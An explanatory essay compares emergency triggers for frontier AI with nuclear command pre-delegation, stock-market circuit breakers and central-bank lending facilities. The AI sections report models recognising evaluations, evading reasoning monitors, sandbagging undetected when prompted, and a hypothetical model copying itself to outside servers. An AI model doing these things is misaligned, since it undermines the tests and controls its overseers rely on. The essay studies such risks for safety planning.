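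A tripwire capability should meet five criteria. There must be a plausible account of how it would lead to harm. The safeguards against it must be hard to build, since a company can adopt easy ones immediately. Without safeguards, there should be a real chance of damage above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of damage above $10 billion. The capability must be described precisely enough to guide the design of a test, and it should be one that might appear fairly soon.

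Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a *limit evaluation*, the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so.

| Tripwire capability | Possible limit evaluation |
|---|---|
| Guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Non-experts attempt safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the AI |
| Raising moderately funded state weapons programmes to the level of a top team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need leading experts |
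| Raising a moderately funded state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Cyber experts use the AI to attack organisations that have agreed to take part |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Security researchers use the AI and compare how many flaws they find |
| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Experts use the AI to try to beat the usual cost of changing a vote |
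| Automating AI research or greatly speeding it up | The AI does the existing work of researchers and engineers |

Most tests in use when Karnofsky wrote, such as questions about biological weapons, were much easier than limit evaluations. If a model fails an easy test, its developer can be fairly confident that it lacks the dangerous ability, but passing is only weak evidence that it has the ability. A model that passes a limit evaluation might still fail in the real world, but no practical test could show this. Karnofsky therefore thinks the developer should assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the ability and act accordingly.

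The last tripwire matters most in a fast takeoff. It is triggered if either AI can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at similar cost, or AI progress becomes dramatically faster than it was in 2022–2024. A speed-up can be measured only after it has begun, and the measurement doesn't show its cause, as the disagreement over the 2026 speed-up illustrates. The tripwire also has no single obvious response, because faster research could bring many dangers at once. Karnofsky therefore suggests preparing for a wide range of them, from stolen models to conflict between countries, before AI reaches this point.

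### If-then rules in company policies

A *frontier safety policy* lists thresholds of dangerous AI ability, how the company will test for them and the safeguards it will add at each one. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's thresholds cover weapons and automated AI research, for example, while OpenAI's cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. California now requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework. Companies can still rewrite the details, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

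OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes how the company responded when the model met one of these thresholds. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This rating required safeguards even for use inside the company, so OpenAI encrypted the model's files, monitored all its tool use and paused any work that did not yet comply.

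So the if-then rule changed the company's behavior. But OpenAI was already using the model when it paused the non-compliant work, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that models can do harm before release. A test on a finished model can come too late for dangers that arise inside the company. To address this, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to estimate when they will reach the next level of risk. Such a forecast could serve as a readiness trigger, giving the company time to build safeguards before the model exists.

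In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold. This rule is more cautious than waiting for a positive result, and it keeps an ambiguous test from delaying the response.

### China's four emergency phases

Under Chinese law, authorities manage emergencies in four phases. They try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, monitor for early signs and issue warnings, respond to limit the harm, and help affected areas recover. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI and define four severity levels for incidents.

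Zhang and colleagues argue that frontier safety policies would fit into the first half of this system. Writing down thresholds and the safeguards for each belongs to prevention and preparedness. Testing models against those thresholds at set intervals and watching for suspicious user requests belong to monitoring and early warning. Companies that rent out computing power could also look for models copying themselves. After a model crosses a threshold or an incident occurs, the response phase would include restricting access to the model, and the recovery phase would include investigations and exercises. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require such policies.

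The advantage of this approach is that officials already know the procedure and who is responsible for each part, but suitable triggers are less developed. Chinese AI rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security, and the three Chinese companies that promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks have not done so.

A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI comes closer. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on development or release. The two lines resemble the two flood triggers in Bangladesh, except that the red line has several possible responses instead of one specified response.

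### Why AI triggers are harder to read

The flood planners in Bangladesh had records of past floods, so they could choose as their trigger a flow that the river exceeds about once in five years. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes to use in working out what test score should cause alarm.

Test scores are also noisy. Suppose the trigger is a score of at least 50 on a test of 100 tasks. A model that would solve 48% of such tasks in the long run will reach that score about 38% of the time by luck. Repeating the test or adding tasks reduces the noise but takes time.

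Scoring choices also matter. A model may refuse a dangerous request that it could have carried out, so OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it estimates a model's maximum capability. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's safety report, suggests that this adjustment produced a few large jumps in the model's biology scores. A model that refuses more often can therefore look more capable than it is.

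Unlike a river, an AI model may also recognise that it is being measured and behave differently. Forkast, a news site, reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than its predecessor. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

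Whether a model recognises a test would matter less if models always performed as well as they could. But when OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being caught. This shows that it can hide an ability when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. Even so, a low score is now weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, so a rule that acts only on high scores may miss a dangerous model. Companies could instead add safeguards unless they have good evidence that the ability is absent, but they would respond to more false alarms.

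Signs also differ in who can see the evidence for them. The flood forecasts came from public forecasting services, and an independent firm checked the pandemic criteria using data from the World Health Organization. An AI company usually runs the tests itself and decides whether its model has met the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reported that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first externally released model to reach that level. Outsiders can't tell from that announcement whether an unreleased model had reached it earlier.

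Some companies promise to tell governments when a model reaches certain thresholds. Google DeepMind's policy, for instance, provides for sharing information with the appropriate authorities. This helps only if the company tests often enough and reports the result promptly. A government that wants to use such a trigger needs either access to unreleased models or a rule requiring companies to report a crossed threshold immediately.

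## Nuclear weapons: decisions delegated in advance and launch on warning

Governments that fear a nuclear attack own the satellites and radars that would detect it, so they don't depend on a company to warn them. They still have very little time to respond, because a missile flies from Russia to the United States in about half an hour. Since the 1950s they have planned possible responses in advance, given commanders permission to act if the leaders are dead, and built weapons that can survive a first strike.

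*Launch on warning* means firing land-based missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attack destroys them. Launching only saves the missiles from being destroyed in their silos and doesn't stop the incoming warheads, so the time to respond ends when the warheads reach the silos.

### From detection to launch

Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, describe the American procedure. They wrote the study at the Institute for Defense Analyses after Congress asked how the president could get more time. If Russia fired land-based missiles at American silos, the steps would be roughly these:

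1. Infrared satellites and long-range radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect the missiles.
2. Analysts judge whether the attack is real. Two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles must agree, and the analysts also consider the international situation.
3. Officers hold a conference call and bring in the president if the threat looks serious.
4. Military advisers describe the options, and the president picks one or decides not to launch.
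5. The order goes out as a coded message, and crews authenticate it and launch.

NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, estimates that the last step takes about 2 minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for missiles on submarines. If the incoming missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, that leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for everything else. Much of that time is spent confirming that the attack is real. NTI estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading critic of the system, put the limit at 10 minutes, according to the Japan Times (2017). By comparison, Kennedy took about four days to decide on a blockade during the Cuban missile crisis.

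A missile fired from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in about 15 minutes or less. The table is based on NTI's shorter estimate and the assumption that the earlier steps take equally long in both cases.

| | Land-based attack | Submarine attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | About 30 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Launching American land-based missiles | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Detection, assessment, briefing and sending the order | About 25 minutes | About 25 minutes |
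| Left for the president | 2–3 minutes | None (about 12 minutes too few) |

Better sensors can't add much decision time, because the missile's flight time sets the limit. Chambers and colleagues estimate that even perfect detection would gain only seconds or minutes. Authorising a launch takes no extra time, since the president alone has the legal power to order one. Checking the result would come too late, because nobody can call a missile back.

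### Choosing from a menu

Nobody could plan a nuclear strike from scratch in three minutes, so US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, keeps a set of finished plans with different aims and timings. Planners could adapt one to the situation if they had hours or days, but if there were only minutes, the president would probably have to choose one as written.

These plans prepare options in advance but leave the decision to the president, who still has to judge whether the attack is real and whether any of the options makes sense. Chambers and colleagues stress that a president may always wait or choose a non-nuclear response.

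A president who must decide quickly can choose only from options that planners have already prepared. The first unified American war plan, in 1960, called for a massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc, including China. General David Shoup, the Marine Corps commandant, objected that this was unfair to China if it had done nothing to provoke the attack. A later version let the president spare individual countries. Presidents Nixon, in 1974, and Carter, in 1980, still had to press the Pentagon for smaller options (Burr, 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*).

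Chambers and colleagues propose a handbook for crises with each nuclear-armed adversary. It would set out the decisions leaders might face, the information they would need for each and whom they should consult. Chambers and colleagues accept that nobody can predict the exact circumstances, so the handbook would prepare leaders to deliberate quickly without committing them to a decision in advance.

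### Eisenhower's instructions to commanders

Prepared options don't help if an attack kills the person who has to choose between them. In the mid-1950s President Eisenhower approved instructions for using nuclear weapons in the air defence of American territory, and in May 1957 he signed a broader authorisation. This was *pre-delegation*, giving subordinates advance permission to make a decision normally reserved for a superior. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) contains the detailed instructions that followed, although parts remain secret.

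In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, summarised in a memo what the rules allowed. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret government records, later published the memo.

| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers approach through the upper atmosphere, or a submarine at sea is about to fire at the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them without consulting the president |
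| Soviet forces attack American forces overseas | Try to reach the president. If that fails, or if only immediate action can avert a catastrophic defeat, use nuclear weapons on the attacking forces, but not automatically on Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States | Try to reach the president. If that fails, the head of Strategic Air Command orders an attack on Soviet territory |

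Commanders therefore had the most freedom where their weapons would explode far from cities. If a mistake could start a general nuclear war, they had to make "every effort" to reach the president, unless the attempt would endanger their command.

Eisenhower added several safeguards:

- The instructions described the kinds of major attack that counted, so that a minor clash would not set them off.
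- Commanders had to confirm an attack on the United States through procedures the president had approved.
- The permission lapsed as soon as they could reach the president or a successor.
- They could not pass it down to lower commanders without the president's specific approval.
- Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that nobody else had seen them.

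The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* describes two further limits in a February 1957 draft. Commanders could use only the number and size of weapons they needed against military targets, and they had to report to the president immediately afterwards.

Eisenhower also tightened the wording himself, so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". But the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. Burr points out that the American commander in Europe could have responded to an overwhelming conventional invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons.

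Kennedy left the rules in force, and Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964. In that year's presidential campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, raised pre-delegation, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Scholars first wrote publicly about the instructions in the early 1980s, so for more than two decades outsiders could not check them for mistakes.

The pre-delegation instructions had a serious flaw. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, they called for an almost automatic full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended a change, and Walt Rostow, his national security adviser, told him, "This was dangerous." Under the revised rules, commanders could order a limited response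 against the country responsible, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Burr found no public evidence of whether pre-delegation still exists in some form.

Eisenhower's safeguards dealt mainly with when commanders could act. The worst flaw was in the actions planned for them, which three presidents had approved.

### What the Soviet Perimeter system automated

The Soviet Union also feared losing its leaders. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a secret system called Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, that could automatically launch thousands of warheads if an attack killed the top commanders. Later evidence suggests that it was less automatic than Blair thought. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, cites Soviet documents showing that the leadership discussed a fully automatic mode but never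 put it into operation.

In peacetime, the Soviet command network could not physically carry a launch order. After an alarm, the leaders could send a *preliminary command* that connected the network. They would then normally wait to order a launch until sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The preliminary command resembles the readiness trigger for flood aid in Bangladesh, since it completed the slow preparation without committing anyone to the final step.

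A reserve command post could order the launch if the leaders died. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on the Russian system, gives three conditions:

- equipment confirmed that contact with the supreme commander was lost;
- sensors recorded nuclear explosions on national territory;
- the supreme commander had already authorised this kind of retaliation.

Perimeter's command rockets would then fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and codes. Missiles in silos could launch on this signal without any action by their crews, even if all other communications had failed. Perimeter automated the sending of the order and much of the launch, but people still decided whether to fire the command rockets. In the early 1980s, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), the Soviet officer Valery Yarynich visited the bunkers where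 a handful of duty officers might have had to make that decision. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom these officers had.

The original design went further. Once someone had activated the system, it would have launched the command rockets unless it received an order to stop within a set time. The Soviet Union rejected this plan partly because a stop order might not get through.

### Deterrence and the danger of haste

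Supporters of these arrangements argue that an enemy has less reason to attack the leadership if retaliation will follow anyway. Chambers and colleagues make a similar case for keeping the option to launch quickly, because an attacker then can't count on destroying American missiles on the ground. The physicist Richard Garwin also thought launch on warning could strengthen deterrence, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

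Deterrence works only if the enemy knows about the threat, and Yarynich thought it was "utter stupidity" to keep Perimeter secret. American pre-delegation was also secret, in part to hide it from allied governments. Eisenhower's secretary of state warned that if they learned of the instructions, they might try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces.

Perimeter's designers also hoped to reduce the pressure to act on a doubtful warning. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can activate the system, wait for better information and cancel if the alarm is false.

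Blair's main objection was that a decision made in a few minutes mostly follows a script. With so little time, choosing from the list of strikes that officers present may feel easier than questioning the warning. Michael Hayden, a retired general quoted by NTI, said the system "is not designed to debate the decision". Blair and other critics wanted to remove the option of launching so quickly, for example by making the missiles take longer to prepare.

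Chambers and colleagues reject that proposal. They cite a 2010 Pentagon review, which concluded that an enemy might attack before the United States had finished putting its missiles back on alert. They consider a massive launch when there has been no attack extremely unlikely, because officials caught the American false alarms, including those of 1979 and 1980, before any president had to decide. They worry more that leaders in a real war would misread what the enemy had done or why. The military has made the conference calls more conversational to reduce the influence of the script, and the study recommends that the process never pressure a president to choose a strike.

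A few decades without a mistaken launch are somewhat reassuring, but they can't rule out a rare catastrophe, and nobody can count the attacks that deterrence prevented. The case for launching within minutes also depends on how much a country would lose by waiting.

### How submarines made waiting possible

Missile submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and in 2019 Chambers and colleagues saw no credible threat to them. If an attack destroyed every American silo, the submarines could still retaliate hours or days later. They take 12 minutes to launch, compared with 2 for missiles in silos, but the delay hardly matters if the submarines can stay hidden.

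The president can therefore retaliate even without deciding within half an hour. The United States has also put a single warhead on each land-based missile, so that losing a missile means losing only one warhead. Several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. Preparing the ability to retaliate later has largely replaced preparing the decision in advance, and this made the half-hour deadline much less important, although the warning comes no earlier and the president decides no faster.

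The Soviet Union achieved something similar on land with mobile missile launchers. One Soviet document estimated that only about 15% of them would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. This helps explain why Soviet leaders could plan to wait for confirmed explosions. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data about incoming ballistic missiles. Podvig thinks the change may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the basic procedure has probably stayed the same.

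Surviving submarines are useful only if someone can send them an order. A president who fears losing contact with them may still feel pressure to act early, so Chambers and colleagues recommend strengthening communications as well as the forces. The United States has kept the option of launching on warning, even though the submarines make it much less necessary.

### Promises to keep people in control

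The United States, Britain and France have pledged that people, not AI systems, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. In November 2024 the United States and China jointly affirmed that people should keep control over this decision. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that in May 2026 the American government repeated its promise to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. Russia has called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint", but that statement covers military AI in general rather than nuclear weapons specifically.

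Countries with nuclear weapons have been less willing to support a common rule. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command systems. It calls for human control over these systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* reports that 118 countries voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. No country with nuclear weapons voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

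These promises also don't solve the problem of time. A president who has three minutes to choose from a prepared list still counts as a human in the loop. If AI systems assess the attack and recommend the response, the president may formally decide but have no time to check the assessment or the recommendation.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

An AI company could copy much of Eisenhower's scheme. Suppose a model starts copying itself to outside servers at 3 a.m. and no executive answers the phone. The engineer on duty could have permission to cut the connection if two independent monitoring systems confirm the copying. The engineer would report at once, and the permission would end when an executive took over. The engineer might be allowed to take small steps, such as pausing one test, without calling an executive first. The company could also prepare several responses of different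 sizes, so that the engineer doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and shutting down every model.

Deterrence applies less well to AI. Much of the benefit of being able to launch nuclear weapons quickly comes from deterring enemies who know about it beforehand. A malfunctioning model may not respond to threats, so a shutdown rule has to be justified by the harm it prevents.

Missile attack was also a well-understood threat, and engineers could calculate flight times and design sensors around them. Even so, Chambers and colleagues found that the American command system was built for a massive Cold War attack and was less suited to the more likely danger of limited nuclear use during a long conventional war. AI planners know much less about what they will face, so any detailed rule they write is more likely to be designed for the wrong emergency.

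The largest difference is that nobody can recall a missile, whereas a company can usually restart a paused model, so the company can act on much weaker evidence than a president could. Nuclear planners used the same distinction. Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* reproduces instructions telling a commander to warn the crews of retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. Pausing an AI system can still do harm if hospitals depend on it. But if a model is copying itself, waiting may do harm that nobody can undo, because the company may never find all the copies.

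## Finance: trading halts and standing lending facilities

If share prices fall by a set amount in one day, a *circuit breaker* stops all trading on a stock exchange for a fixed time, after which trading resumes. Central banks prepare for panics by keeping lending facilities permanently open, so that a bank whose customers are withdrawing their money can borrow quickly against its assets. Both measures have been used in real emergencies, which makes them easier to judge than nuclear plans that nobody has carried out.

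### From the 1987 crash to the current rule

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential commission concluded that planned halts would be far better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". American exchanges adopted the first planned halts in 1988. The exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) traces how they have changed the rule since.

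At first, trading stopped for an hour after the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours after it fell 400, which then meant 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points, but when the first halt came, on 27 October 1997, the Dow was down only 4.54%. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, and 24 minutes later the Dow hit the second limit, which closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, pointed out that the Dow had fallen by at least as large a percentage as the first limit on 11 earlier days since 1945. The two limits were also close together, and fear of the full closure may have added to the selling.

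In 1998 the exchanges switched to halting trading after falls of 10, 20 and 30%. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 did not trigger a halt, because the Dow dropped only about 9% before rebounding within minutes. The earlier rule had halted trading unnecessarily and the 1998 rule had arguably failed to halt it when needed, so in 2012 the exchanges chose thresholds in between. The current rule measures how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

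| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The exchanges arrived at these numbers after two bad days in the market. They could learn from mistakes because the mistaken halts of 1997 stopped trading for only about an hour. A regulator choosing thresholds for dangerous AI may not be able to learn this way, because a mistake could do much more harm.

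### The four halts of March 2020

Software triggers market-wide trading halts in the US without a person's approval. It checks the index every second and signals the exchanges to stop trading when the index falls past a threshold. As COVID-19 spread, the index fell past the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020.

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
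| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts covered more than 9,000 stocks and worked as planned. The Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures was the slowest to stop, where staff halted trading by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts were traded. The exchanges had also practised, with four tests a year. While preparing for one in 2019, they discovered that their plans for reopening after a full-day closure differed, and they have since agreed on a common procedure.

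The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Prices fell further after every halt, but second-to-second price swings shrank, and every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group was made up of exchanges reviewing their own rule, advised by firms that trade on them, and it could not observe how the market would have behaved without the halts. The World Federation of Exchanges also reports that selling pressure eased after trading resumed, in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, but it is the exchanges' own industry group.

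*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. Just after trading resumed, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the halts were needed. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the threshold, Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Investors had learned that a pandemic was about to damage the economy, and lower prices were a reasonable response. The evidence that the halts did little damage is therefore better than the evidence that they helped.

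### China's circuit breaker of January 2016

China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the previous year. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day.

The breaker went off on its first day of trading, Monday 4 January. After the 15-minute halt, losses took only seven minutes to reach 7%, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On Thursday 7 January the market closed after 14 minutes of trading, which Quartz's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016) describes as the shortest trading day recorded in China. That evening the authorities suspended the rule from the next day. A spokesman for the regulator said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but its negative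 effects had outweighed the positive ones, Reuters reported in *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

The Chinese rule had much the same faults as the American rule of 1997. Its first threshold was low for a volatile market, and its second was only two percentage points beyond the first. When trading resumed after the first halt, investors knew that a small further fall would leave them unable to sell until the next day.

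### The magnet effect

Suppose the market is down 6% and a fall of 7% will close it until tomorrow. An investor who may need cash this afternoon has a reason to sell now. Selling pushes prices down a little, which brings the closure nearer and gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in theory that halts can increase price swings by leading people to trade earlier than they otherwise would. In the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), investors dislike holding shares they can't sell during a halt, so as a halt becomes more likely, the price has to drop further before anyone will buy. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) finds that a very tight breaker can encourage people to sell early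 to get ahead of others, because it limits how much they lose if they are wrong. But in this model, a tight breaker is still the best choice when a later shock is fairly likely, because it prevents a lot of wasteful early selling.

The strongest evidence for the magnet effect comes from China. *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order-driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) analysed more than 30 million observations of trading in individual companies' shares. It found that prices tended to fall further as the market neared a threshold, and that this tendency was stronger near the threshold for a full-day closure than near the one for a 15-minute halt. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) also found the effect in Chinese data. In US trading of S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, Chen and colleagues found that price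 swings and trading volume grew as the market came closer to a halt. But markets are usually volatile when they fall sharply, so it is hard to know how much of this the circuit breaker caused.

The March 2020 halts offer some evidence against the magnet effect, in which a nearby halt threshold draws prices toward it as traders rush to sell. On all four days the index fell past 7% and then stopped at different levels short of 13%, so the MWCB Working Group saw no sign that either threshold was pulling it down. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues) examines nine halts in six countries that month. Prices moved faster as the limit approached, but in most cases trading volume fell, which may mean that the cause was more buyers withdrawing than sellers rushing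 in. Three of the four American halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left hardly any time for a rush to develop.

Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, found earlier research inconsistent, partly because market-wide halts are rare. Still, the Chinese and American results are compatible, because investors have more to fear from being locked in for a day than for 15 minutes, and the index has never reached the 20% threshold that closes the American market for the day since the current rule began.

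Rules for AI could have a similar effect. If a company knows that one more improvement in a model's test scores will stop its training for six months, it might rush to release the model or start other training runs first. A pause of a few days would give it less reason to hurry.

### How a standing facility turns assets into cash

Banks lend out or invest most of the money that customers deposit, so even a sound bank can run out of cash if too many people withdraw at once. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, lends to such banks through its *discount window*. A loan might go like this:

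1. Months ahead, the bank signs the legal agreements.
2. It pledges *collateral*, meaning assets that the Federal Reserve can keep if the bank doesn't repay. Suppose these are government bonds with a market value of $100 million.
3. The Federal Reserve subtracts a safety margin of, say, 5%, so the bank can borrow up to $95 million.
4. One afternoon the bank asks for $80 million, and the Federal Reserve adds the money to its account.
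5. The next day the bank repays the loan with interest, which at 4.5% a year comes to about $10,000.

A bank that completes the first three steps in advance can get cash the same day. The Federal Home Loan Banks, 11 government-sponsored lenders, make similar loans. They typically provide the money within minutes to established members that have pledged enough collateral, according to *Federal Home Loan Banks* (2024), a review by Congress's auditor, GAO.

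Central banks also lend to one another. In a *swap line*, the Federal Reserve trades dollars for a foreign central bank's currency, and the two banks later reverse the trade at the same exchange rate. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to banks in its country and bears the loss if they default. In 2013 the Federal Reserve and the central banks of Canada, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and the euro area made their swap lines permanent.

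A *repo* is a loan in the form of a sale. A securities dealer sells government bonds to the Federal Reserve today and agrees to buy them back tomorrow at a slightly higher price. The Federal Reserve opened a standing repo facility in 2021, after sudden shortages of overnight cash in 2019 and 2020. In all these arrangements, borrowers know the terms before a panic but still choose whether to borrow.

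### Improvised in 2008, reused in 2020

During the financial crisis that began in August 2007, the Federal Reserve had to design many of its facilities as one market after another stopped functioning, so in March 2020 it could reuse those designs.

| Purpose | First announced in the 2007–2009 crisis | Step taken in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars for foreign central banks | 12 December 2007 | Cheaper loans on existing swap lines, 15 March |
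| Loans to securities dealers | 16 March 2008 | Announced again, 17 March |
| Support for money market funds | 19 September 2008 | New version announced, 18 March |
| Purchases of companies' short-term debt | 7 October 2008 | Announced again, 17 March |
| Support for consumer and business loans | 25 November 2008 | Announced again, 23 March |

Announcing the lending facilities took almost a year in the earlier crisis and nine days in the pandemic. Preparation doesn't explain the whole difference. The earlier crisis spread in stages, so nobody needed all the facilities at once, while the pandemic hit every market within weeks.

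The old designs also saved less time on execution than on decisions. The facility for short-term company debt started 20 days after its announcement in 2008 and 28 days after in 2020. A new programme for medium-sized businesses, announced in spring 2020, began buying loans only in July. Announcements can calm a market before any money moves, because lenders who expect support are less afraid to lend. But a planner who needs staff to act on the day should not expect a written design to be enough.

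The Federal Reserve also already had the legal power to lend in emergencies, so it did not have to wait for Congress to act, as the Treasury had to for the 2008 bank rescue. Since 2010, however, it has needed the Treasury Secretary's approval for such programmes.

### Silicon Valley Bank's last two days

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. At the end of 2022 it had about $209 billion in assets and $175 billion in deposits, according to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *SVB Failure Fact Sheet* (2023). It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. The bonds lost value as rates rose, and over 90% of the deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

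On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced a large loss on bonds it had sold. On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits. On Friday morning the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion that day, which would have brought the two-day total to about four-fifths of its year-end deposits. The California regulator closed the bank that day.

The discount window was open throughout, but the bank had pledged most of its useful collateral to the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, which had already lent it $30 billion. On Thursday afternoon, the bank asked the Home Loan Bank for $20 billion more. GAO explains that the Home Loan Bank could not provide the money because the request was large and came late in the day, and its staff needed to understand what was happening.

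Silicon Valley Bank then tried to move spare collateral to the Federal Reserve, but the Home Loan Bank first had to work out how much it needed to keep. Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed* reports that Silicon Valley Bank also tried to transfer $20 billion of assets held at BNY Mellon, but had missed that day's deadline for instructions. Silicon Valley Bank failed before the transfers were complete. A week later, after getting its money back, the Home Loan Bank released collateral with a market value of about $50 billion.

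Observers disagree about whether a faster loan would have saved the bank. *Lender of Last Resort* (2025) argues that it was still solvent and failed because of operational obstacles and regulators' decisions. But its unrealised losses on bonds were nearly as large as its shareholders' capital, and a loan would not have recovered them. According to Bank Director (2024), discount window loans would probably not have prevented the failure.

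First Republic Bank is a useful comparison because its collateral did arrive. Over the weekend of 11–12 March, it signed an agreement with the same Home Loan Bank and the Federal Reserve that let it shift collateral between them. It borrowed as much as $109 billion from the discount window, and large banks deposited another $30 billion. It survived seven more weeks before regulators closed it and sold it to JPMorgan Chase. The loans gave everyone time to look for a solution and regulators time to run an auction, but did not repair the bank's business.

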